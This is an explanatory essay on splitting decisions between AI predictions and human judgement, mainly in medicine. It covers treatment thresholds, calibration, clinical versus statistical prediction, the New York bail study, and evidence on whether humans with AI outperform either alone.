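# When AI Predicts and Humans Decide: The Case for the Partnership and Where It Fails

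## What does it mean for a machine to predict and a human to decide?

Many organisations now split decisions between an artificial intelligence (AI) system and a person. The system uses data to estimate what is likely, such as the probability that a patient has cancer, and the person chooses what to do. Hospitals work this way when software marks suspicious areas on a scan. In some courts, judges see a risk score when they set bail, and in some child protection agencies, caseworkers see one when they screen reports of neglect. Most of the research on this arrangement comes from medicine.

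*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of a Mr Patel, who has a mass in his liver. A machine uses his images and demographic details to estimate a 66.6% chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. This is a prediction, an estimate of something unknown from available data. Someone must then work out the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of the three cases. This is judgement, which means deciding how much each possible outcome of each action matters. The decision is the choice between biopsy and no biopsy, based on both the prediction and the judgement. The outcome is what then happens to Mr Patel. It is a poor test of the decision, because a biopsy that finds a harmless lump and causes a bleed may still have been the right choice given a one-in-three chance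 of cancer.

Two doctors can therefore accept the same prediction and disagree about the biopsy without either being wrong about the facts. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy, short but not abnormally so, whose family is considering growth hormone. The specialist may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a gain in height that could be zero. The boy may think that even a possible two centimetres is worth it, and the insurer may not. Better data on the drug would resolve only part of this disagreement.

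The idea of such a partnership is older than machine learning. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, in which he proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that leads up to a decision. From a record of his own working hours, he estimated that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which treated a person together with their tools, language, methods and training as one system to improve. Medicine had a parallel tradition, which Yu and colleagues trace to the pioneers of medical decision analysis in the 1950s and their successors, who tried to separate the probability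 of an event from its utility, a number for how good or bad the event would be.

### What cheap prediction does to the value of judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb start from the claim that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, in the statistical sense of using available information to generate missing information. If so, AI makes prediction, one ingredient of a decision, cheap. They ask whether that makes the other ingredient, judgement, more or less valuable.

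In the model, a decision maker faces one of two states of the world. A safe action has the same payoff, S, in either state. A risky action has a payoff of either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. Unusually, the decision maker does not know at the outset which payoff the risky action has in each state. Prediction reveals the state, while judgement, which takes time, reveals the risky action's payoff.

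For example, suppose R is 10, S is 6 and r is 0, the two states are equally likely, and the risky action has an even chance of being the good one in each state.

- With neither prediction nor judgement, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision maker plays safe and gets 6.
- A perfect prediction on its own changes nothing. Someone who knows the state but has no idea what the risky action is worth in it still expects 5, and still plays safe.
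- With instant, free judgement but no prediction, the decision maker takes the risk only if it pays in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is 7.
- With both, the decision maker takes the risk whenever it pays in the state that actually holds, which is half the time. The average is 8.

So the same prediction is worth nothing to someone without judgement and 1 to someone with it. Economists call prediction and judgement complements because more of one raises the value of the other.

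Prediction and judgement become substitutes, however, when judgement is almost effortless. In the model, judging takes time, and Agrawal and colleagues measure the quality of judgement by the fraction of a payoff that remains after the delay. In the example, prediction is worth nothing when that fraction is below 0.75, because nobody would bother to judge at all. Above that, the value of prediction rises to about 1.17 when the fraction is near 0.94, then falls to 1 when judgement is instant. A person who judges almost without effort can think through both states in advance, and so has less need to know which one is coming.

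None of this requires a human unless only humans can do judgement, which the chapter assumes in a footnote. The algebra would be the same if a second machine worked out the payoffs. The economists made the assumption because no AI at the time could recover a utility function that exists in a person's head, but they had already seen how it might weaken. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out that every time a human overrides the machine because of some hidden cost, the override becomes data from which the machine can learn when such costs arise. They expect rare events, privacy and workers' reluctance to train their own replacements to limit this learning. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepts that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgement. He adds that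 an organisation that picks an AI vendor is already delegating part of its sense of what matters.

Language models make that delegation easy to see. Yu and colleagues gave the short boy's case to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and told it to take the part of the physician, then the insurer, then the parents. It argued from each viewpoint. Without such an instruction, it would still have a default recommendation, shaped by its training data and the people who rated its answers during training. Such a system supplies a judgement along with its prediction, whether or not the doctor wanted one.

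Even where humans do all the judging, better prediction does not make every kind of judgement more valuable. In the 2018 paper, a person with poor predictions chooses the safe action, so only discovering a hidden advantage of the risky action can change the choice. With good predictions, the person takes the risky action more often, and discovering a hidden drawback can then change the choice. For example, if a surgeon has an accurate forecast that an operation will succeed, the most useful discovery is a drawback, such as that the patient lives alone and could not manage the recovery.

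*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a physician who tries less hard at diagnosis once an AI system helps. In the worked example, accuracy rises anyway, and the gain is largest for physicians with good judgement, meaning those who are good at turning a diagnosis into a treatment. In the general model, effort can fall so far that accuracy also falls, and good judgement then no longer makes the tool more valuable.

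In the 2018 paper, the more kinds of case a person oversees, the worse they judge each one. Their best policy is to concentrate on the cases where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction determine the rest, including some that human attention would have improved. Agrawal and colleagues call the machine's control over those remaining cases real authority, as opposed to the formal authority that the human keeps. A machine can therefore decide most cases in a hospital even if the hospital's policy assigns every decision to a physician.

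### When a probability is high enough to act on

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, gave medicine a formula for joining a probability to a judgement. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. A patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not, which makes four possible results, each with its own utility. Let B, the benefit, be the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. Let H, the harm, be the utility of leaving a healthy patient alone minus the utility of treating that patient. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

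p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose that treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so B = 9, H = 1, and the threshold is 10%. For a patient who finds the treatment harder to bear, or has less to gain, B might be 3 with H still 1, which makes the threshold 25%. If an AI system predicts a 15% risk for both patients, treating the first gains 1.35 on average and loses 0.85, so the doctor should treat. Treating the second gains 0.45 and loses the same 0.85, so the doctor should not treat, even though the prediction is the same and equally accurate.

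Often a doctor can also order another test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in such cases. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two, because that is the only range where its result can change whether the doctor treats.

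*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) estimates B and H for ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of every 100 women with a missed cancer, it estimates that 95 die or suffer severe illness, against 15 of every 100 whose cancer doctors find and treat, so the benefit of finding it, B, is 80. Needless surgery causes serious complications in about 5 of 100 women, so H is 5 and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. This calculation weighs every serious harm equally, but a patient may not, so decision analysts also ask people directly. In the standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues describe, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble between full health and death. The analyst varies the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give the utility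 of the illness.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 7.5% for starting statins, which lower cholesterol, implies a ratio of about 12 to 1, according to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*. Developers of cancer risk algorithms often tune them to a national referral threshold of 3%, a practice that *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticised in December 2025. By the same arithmetic, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral for every type of cancer, although the investigations and the prospects of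 treatment differ considerably.

Software that reports only "positive" or "negative" applies a threshold that somebody chose, perhaps without noticing that the choice involved values. For instance, a developer who picks the threshold with the fewest total errors has assumed that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, which Wynants and colleagues say is rarely appropriate. A doctor who receives "negative" for a patient at 15% risk cannot tell whether the risk was 1% or just under the threshold, and cannot apply that patient's own threshold. A plain category is still the better output in some settings. Wynants and colleagues mention emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate.

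The formula also assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this fails when a doctor is considering drugs to prevent a second blood clot. The new clot is both the disease in question and the harm to avoid, so the classic formula counts it twice. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and compare the predicted risk of a new clot with a threshold, which is the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug caused serious bleeding in 3% of patients and prevented 60% of clots, the threshold would be 5% for a patient who dreads a bleed and a clot equally, and 10% for one who dreads a bleed twice as much. Many medical AI systems predict future events in patients with a known condition, so this version often applies.

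### How good is the prediction?

Suppose an AI system sorts 1,000 patients into three levels of risk, and doctors later find out who had the disease. The figures are invented.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the disease | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | 255 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the test calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative. Neither can be calculated until someone sets a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the patients in the 15% and 50% rows count as positive, so the system catches 95 of the 125 sick patients (a sensitivity of 76%) and clears 570 of the 875 healthy ones (a specificity of 65%). At 25%, the system is the same but only the 50% row counts as positive, so sensitivity drops to 40% and specificity rises to 94%.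 In the data of Wynants and colleagues, raising the ADNEX model's threshold from 6% to 50% likewise lowers its sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raises its specificity from 61% to 90%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a treatment threshold is only as good as the calibration of the probabilities a doctor compares with it. The system in the table is perfectly calibrated: 30 of 600 is 5%, 45 of 300 is 15% and 50 of 100 is 50%. Suppose the software doubled every figure and reported 10%, 30% and 100%. It would still rank the patients in the same order, so its AUC (area under the curve) would stay at about 0.75. This popular measure is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. But a doctor with a threshold of 25% would now treat the 300 patients in the middle row.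 With B = 3 and H = 1, that gains 135 for the 45 who are sick and loses 255 for those who are not.

A score can also include the threshold. Net benefit, described in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold. At a 10% threshold those odds are 1 to 9, so 95 true positives and 305 false positives per 1,000 patients give a net benefit of about 61, compared with 28 for treating everyone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures in five families, and only one family, clinical utility, properly accounts for the consequences of different errors. A high score on a measure from the other four is evidence about the prediction, but it does not show whether anyone will make better decisions with it.

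### Better than whom, and in what order

Claims that a human and an AI system "work better together" can mean two different things. They can mean augmentation, where the human does better with AI than alone, or synergy, where the pair does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose doctors alone get 80 diagnoses in 100 right, the AI system alone gets 88, and doctors using the system get 85. This is augmentation but not synergy, because patients would get more correct diagnoses from the system alone. Some papers call synergy "complementarity", which is easily confused with the economists' term "complements". Prediction can complement a doctor's judgement in the economists' sense, by making it more valuable, even if the pair does not beat the AI system at diagnosis.

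Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, analyse AI predictions that people then combine with their own checks and with other sources. They find that training a model for the highest overall accuracy generally does not make it most valuable to these users.

The order of work also matters, and hospitals and experimenters use several. Sometimes the AI opinion comes first. Software flags a head scan for a suspected bleed and moves it up the list, so the radiologist knows about the suspicion before opening the scan. Sometimes the doctor records an opinion before seeing the prediction, then may revise it. This takes longer, but it lets researchers count how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. In a third arrangement, the doctor sees the case and the prediction at once. For example, colonoscopy software draws a box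 around a possible polyp on the live video, so the doctor has no separate moment to form a view alone.

An AI system can also serve as a second reader. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a further reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Software can replace one of the two radiologists, and its reading then counts as an independent opinion rather than as advice to the other. (Radiologists also use "second reader" for software whose marks they switch on after reading a scan alone, which is the human-first order.) In all of these arrangements, the human and the machine both assess the case, whereas a deferral rule sends some cases to the machine and the rest to a human.

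## Why leave the decision to a human?

The main medical organisations in the United States want doctors to keep making the decisions, and they have chosen a name for the technology that reflects this. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on "augmented intelligence" at its 2018 annual meeting (Medical Xpress, 2018). According to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, the term emphasises the technology's assistive role in enhancing human intelligence rather than replacing it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 80% of physicians reported using AI at work, double the share in 2023.

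The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, uses the same term. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) sets out its position that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning. A second ACP paper (2026) leaves some room for autonomous AI, systems whose output takes effect without a human decision on the individual case. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP wants such systems to be rare, to handle only simple, low-risk decisions, and always to allow a clinician to step in.

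In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues more generally that more automation need not mean less human control, and asks designers to aim for a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment. Shneiderman accepts full automation where there is no time to ask anyone, as with an airbag or an implanted defibrillator.

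In August 2026 the AMA and the non-profit Digital Medicine Society published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework that divides the work in a similar way. Under this framework, AI generates information and identifies patterns. Physicians combine the evidence, deal with uncertainty, weigh competing risks and make decisions that fit the patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. They also help decide which work physicians must lead and where human oversight is essential, and they step in when the technology fails a patient. The framework does not reserve diagnosis or any other task for physicians, because the AMA expects tasks to change. It is a statement of principles and gives no evidence that patients do better under this division, and the AMA has an obvious interest in how the work is divided.

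### Five arguments for a human decider

The argument closest to the framework is that the decision must take the patient's values into account. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP holds that AI cannot appreciate an individual patient's values over time. A doctor who has treated a woman for ten years may know that she would accept a shorter life to keep living at home, even if her record does not mention it.

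But this is an argument for letting the patient decide, not the doctor. Doctors can misread what their patients want, or substitute their own values without noticing. A patient who has already said how much risk would justify treatment has supplied the judgement, and software can compare a predicted risk with that threshold as well as a doctor can. The doctor's advantage is with patients who have no settled preference and need a conversation to form one.

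A doctor may also know a decisive fact that the model does not take into account. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, the best-known critic of human prediction, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data may not include one, but a person can tell without data that the professor will probably stay at home. Researchers now call any case in which the human knows such a decisive fact a broken-leg case.

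In practice, extra facts have helped people much less than the example suggests. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The equation they were compared with used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both, plus other test scores, an eight-page form filled in by the student, and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

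A human can also be held accountable for the decision. A harmed patient can demand reasons from a doctor, and the doctor can lose their licence. The ACP says that AI cannot be accountable to patients, and Shneiderman objects to calling computers "teammates" because responsibility stays with people. In June 2026, the AMA extended the argument to insurers when it opposed replacing a physician's review with autonomous AI in coverage decisions.

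However, a person can answer for a decision without making it. A hospital answers for the results of its blood analysers, although nobody repeats each measurement by hand. The AMA moved towards this view in October 2026 with guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. As Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises it, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who approves hundreds of machine recommendations a day may have little control over any of them, and the approval may then do no more than settle who takes the blame. (The law on this is a separate matter.)

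Many patients also want a person to treat them. In Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The ACP cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uneasy about AI in their care, but published summaries of the ACP's paper disagree about what the survey asked. Psychiatric Times describes the result as discomfort with a physician who relies on AI, while epocrates describes it as a fear that AI would worsen relationships with clinicians.

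Wanting a person at the bedside is different from wanting that person to choose the drug. A nurse can explain and comfort while a machine selects the treatment. In the Psychiatric Times version, people are uncomfortable even with a doctor who uses AI, so the finding counts against the partnership as well as against the machine alone. People may also answer differently when the alternative to AI is a less accurate doctor or a wait of several months. A hospital could respect the preference by letting each patient choose whether a human decides, rather than requiring it for everyone.

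Finally, a human may catch errors that the AI misses. When the AMA adopted its 2018 policy, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said in an announcement that AI combined with a clinician can deliver care that "outperforms what either can do alone". Such synergy is plausible if doctors and machines make different mistakes.

One argument for leaving the decision to a human is that a second opinion can catch the machine's errors. Grove and Meehl had already answered a version of this argument from psychologists who saw no conflict between the two methods because they used both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Somebody has to choose between the two predictions, and a second opinion helps only if that choice is right often enough. The second opinion could also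 come from another machine. The American College of Physicians (ACP) warns that doctors who lose their skills by relying on AI will no longer catch its errors. If that happens, the argument would weaken as the partnership went on.

### The older case against human judgement

Meehl's 1954 book compared two ways of combining the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. The "judgement" that this literature criticises is mostly prediction in an expert's head, not the weighing of outcomes. Meehl found about 20 studies that tested both methods on the same task, and by his later count the mechanical method did at least as well in every one.

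The comparison is only about how to combine facts, so it doesn't show who should collect them. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Their predictions were compared with a scale that added up 30 ratings from the patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Many of these ratings were clinical impressions. The scale put about 81% of the patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. The clinical impressions evidently contained useful information, but the psychiatrists combined it badly.

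Even a crude rule can predict better than people. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, studied formulas that multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. A proper model uses the weights that best fit past data, while an improper one sets them another way, such as by intuition or by weighting every fact equally. In one comparison, students predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at adding them up consistently.

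The largest test of the general claim is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern was the same regardless of the experts' experience, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

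Most of these studies gave the clinicians all the facts used in the formula plus some others, and none gave the formula more facts than the clinicians. Ties therefore count against the clinicians, who also usually cost more. Grove and Meehl counted eight studies that clearly favoured clinicians, and could find no field or profession that the eight had in common. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies in mental health, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

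Critics had long objected that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician deals with one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl reply by asking the reader to imagine two revolvers, one with a single loaded chamber out of six and the other with five. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette only once would still care which gun it was. They do concede a real difficulty behind the objection, because the same person belongs to many groups with different rates and it is not always clear which group to use.

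The evidence against human deciders has limits. It covers only tasks whose outcomes researchers can score, so it cannot show whether a clinician chose well for a patient with unusual priorities. It also compares a human alone with a formula alone, while in the partnership the human sees the formula's answer.

### Why people make too many exceptions

One compromise is to follow the formula except in broken-leg cases. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a study that gave clinicians this freedom in diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians identified 58% correctly on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's result. Inexperienced clinicians identified 63% on their own and 68% with the result. Seeing the result made both groups more accurate, which is augmentation,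 but both would have been more accurate still if they had always followed the rule.

A doctor who overrules a formula too often can do worse than the formula alone. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and two of its 20 errors are broken-leg cases. A doctor who overrules it only in those two raises the total to 82. If the doctor also overrules it in ten cases that merely look unusual, and the formula was right in eight of them, the doctor corrects two more errors but creates eight new ones, and the total falls to 76.

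Ten such cases are easy to find, because anyone who studies a person closely will notice something unusual about them. A broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because it is unmistakable and almost rules out the predicted event. An applicant's nervous manner at interview has neither property, but it can feel just as decisive to the interviewer. When feedback is poor, experience does little to correct the habit of overriding the formula for weak reasons. If a doctor treats a patient against the formula's advice and the patient recovers, the doctor cannot tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

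Meehl advised clinicians who feel sure that a case is different to keep a record of how often that feeling proves right. Few workplaces keep such a record, although the formal conditions for useful overruling depend on this information.

### Judges and bail in New York

Bail judges have the same freedom to treat a case as special. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of several hundred thousand people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then simulated a policy of releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

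If the model had released as many people as the judges did, the simulated rate of missed court dates would have been 24.7% lower. If it had kept that rate the same, 41.9% fewer people would have gone to jail. The judges' errors were especially clear among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, almost half of whom they released. Of those released, 56% failed to appear.

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the outcomes are known only for the people whom judges released. To simulate releasing a jailed defendant, the researchers assumed that the defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed the defendant because of something outside the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If judges often spot such broken-leg cases, jailed defendants are more dangerous than released defendants with similar records,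 and the simulated gains are too large.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's additional detentions prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' did. This test doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released, but it only shows that the model is better at choosing whom else to detain. The estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail therefore still rests on the assumption about similar records.

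The researchers also trained a model to predict from the record whom the judges would release. Decisions based on its predictions led to better simulated results than the judges' own decisions. The model applied the judges' usual policy without their departures from it, so whatever else the judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped. Dawes reported the same pattern at Illinois, where the students' predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with actual grades, and a formula that imitated those predictions had a correlation of 0.50.

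### Can a machine learn judgement too?

These imitations copied how people predict, not how they value outcomes. In the bail study, the city could use the same model to reduce missed court dates, jail fewer people, or do some of each, and more data about defendants would not show which is best. Someone has to decide how many people the city may jail to prevent one missed court date.

Nevertheless, people can write such a judgement down as a rule, such as a treatment threshold, and a city could adopt a similar rule for bail. A machine can also infer the judgement from past decisions. But the people who made those decisions may disagree, as lenient and strict judges do, and the machine will reproduce whatever they wrongly valued. Choosing whose decisions to copy is itself a judgement, and so is deciding when the values of past patients no longer fit present patients.

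If people turn their judgement into a written rule, they still decide, but once for thousands of cases. The argument from values then supports having a human decide an individual case only where the patient's preferences are unknown, unsettled or not covered by the rule. The people who wrote the rule and chose the machine can be held accountable. The argument from missing facts supports having someone look for decisive facts the machine lacks, but if that person finds too many exceptions, it may be safer to let them report the fact and have the rule determine how much it counts. A written rule would not change some patients' wish to have a person decide their case.

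The AMA's recent documents allow for such a change. In August 2026 it called the physician's responsibilities "enduring". Two months later, in the guidance that Kallur summarises, it said that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", and applied this principle to machines. An opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, as Owens reports, already predicts that machines will pass that test in much of medicine. The claim that a second mind catches errors also needs evidence, because it depends on whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

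## Do people with AI decide better than people or AI alone?

People with AI usually decide better than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two. The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well people and the AI did separately and together. Many studies don't test the AI alone, so they can show that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that the combination does better than either alone (synergy). Only 74 of the 5,126 papers in the initial search qualified. They yielded 370 comparisons, because many experiments had several conditions.

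### How large are the gains and losses?

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy or the size of an error, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups. SD is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. If people with AI average 76.5 points, people alone average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

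The average for augmentation was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it.

Synergy, which compares the pair with its better member, averaged −0.23, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would score a little over two points less than its better member. An organisation that cared only about the score would, on average, have done better with that member alone, but it would first have had to find out which one it was.

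The results depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, mentions spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. Average synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks and 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, though, the human and the AI each made the whole decision.

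Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the human was better, the pair did better than either the human or the AI alone, with an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average of −0.54, although people in these experiments still did much better with the AI than without it (0.74). A study that doesn't test the AI alone may therefore report a large benefit from the partnership when the AI would have done better without the human.

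### Hotel reviews and bird photographs

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this reversal with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, not much better than chance. Together they were right 69% of the time, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

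In another task, people identified birds in photographs. The AI again scored 73%, people alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. People must have followed the AI mainly when they would have been wrong and it was right, because the average of the two separate scores is only 77%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, and the two tasks also differ in another way. A person can check a suggested bird against the photograph, but a fake review may contain nothing that gives it away. (What a pair needs in order to beat its better member is a question of its own.)

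### What the averages leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in synergy to real differences between experiments rather than to sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular hospital would fare with a particular tool. Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its output or state its confidence, did not improve the pairs' results on average.

In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of a task to the human and others to the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task produced synergy. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about sharing a decision, and it leaves open whether dividing the work would be better.

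The AI systems tested are also old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A newer system can discuss a case and answer questions, which might help people use it well. But it is also more likely to outperform the human, and pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

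Many participants were students or online workers paid by the task, and some experiments tested them on as few as 15 images. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy. Most experiments used a single measure of accuracy, so preventing a disastrous error counted no more than preventing a minor one.

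Research on health care shows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, reports that most found benefits. However, the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

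### Does practice with feedback help?

People may need experience to learn when to trust an AI system, and few of these experiments provided it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the meta-analysis's 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the typical study, participants did about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or outcome feedback (being shown the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants this feedback.

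Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The gap was wider when the AI explained its output. Average synergy was then −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and 0.30 with it, although the second figure comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

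No experiment gave feedback to a random half of its participants, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. Learning to follow a better AI can also only bring the pair up to the AI's level. To beat it, people must learn where it fails. In the three studies with case-by-case data available, people came to follow the better-performing AI more over time if they had useful signals to learn from, which doctors often lack.

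### Doctors with GPT-4

Three randomised trials tested doctors with GPT-4. In each, doctors had an hour to work through written cases based on real patients, and the graders did not know whether a doctor had used AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors up to six cases to diagnose. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors answered questions on five cases, mostly about treatment and further tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, returned to the six diagnostic cases with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. (The final version of their paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.)

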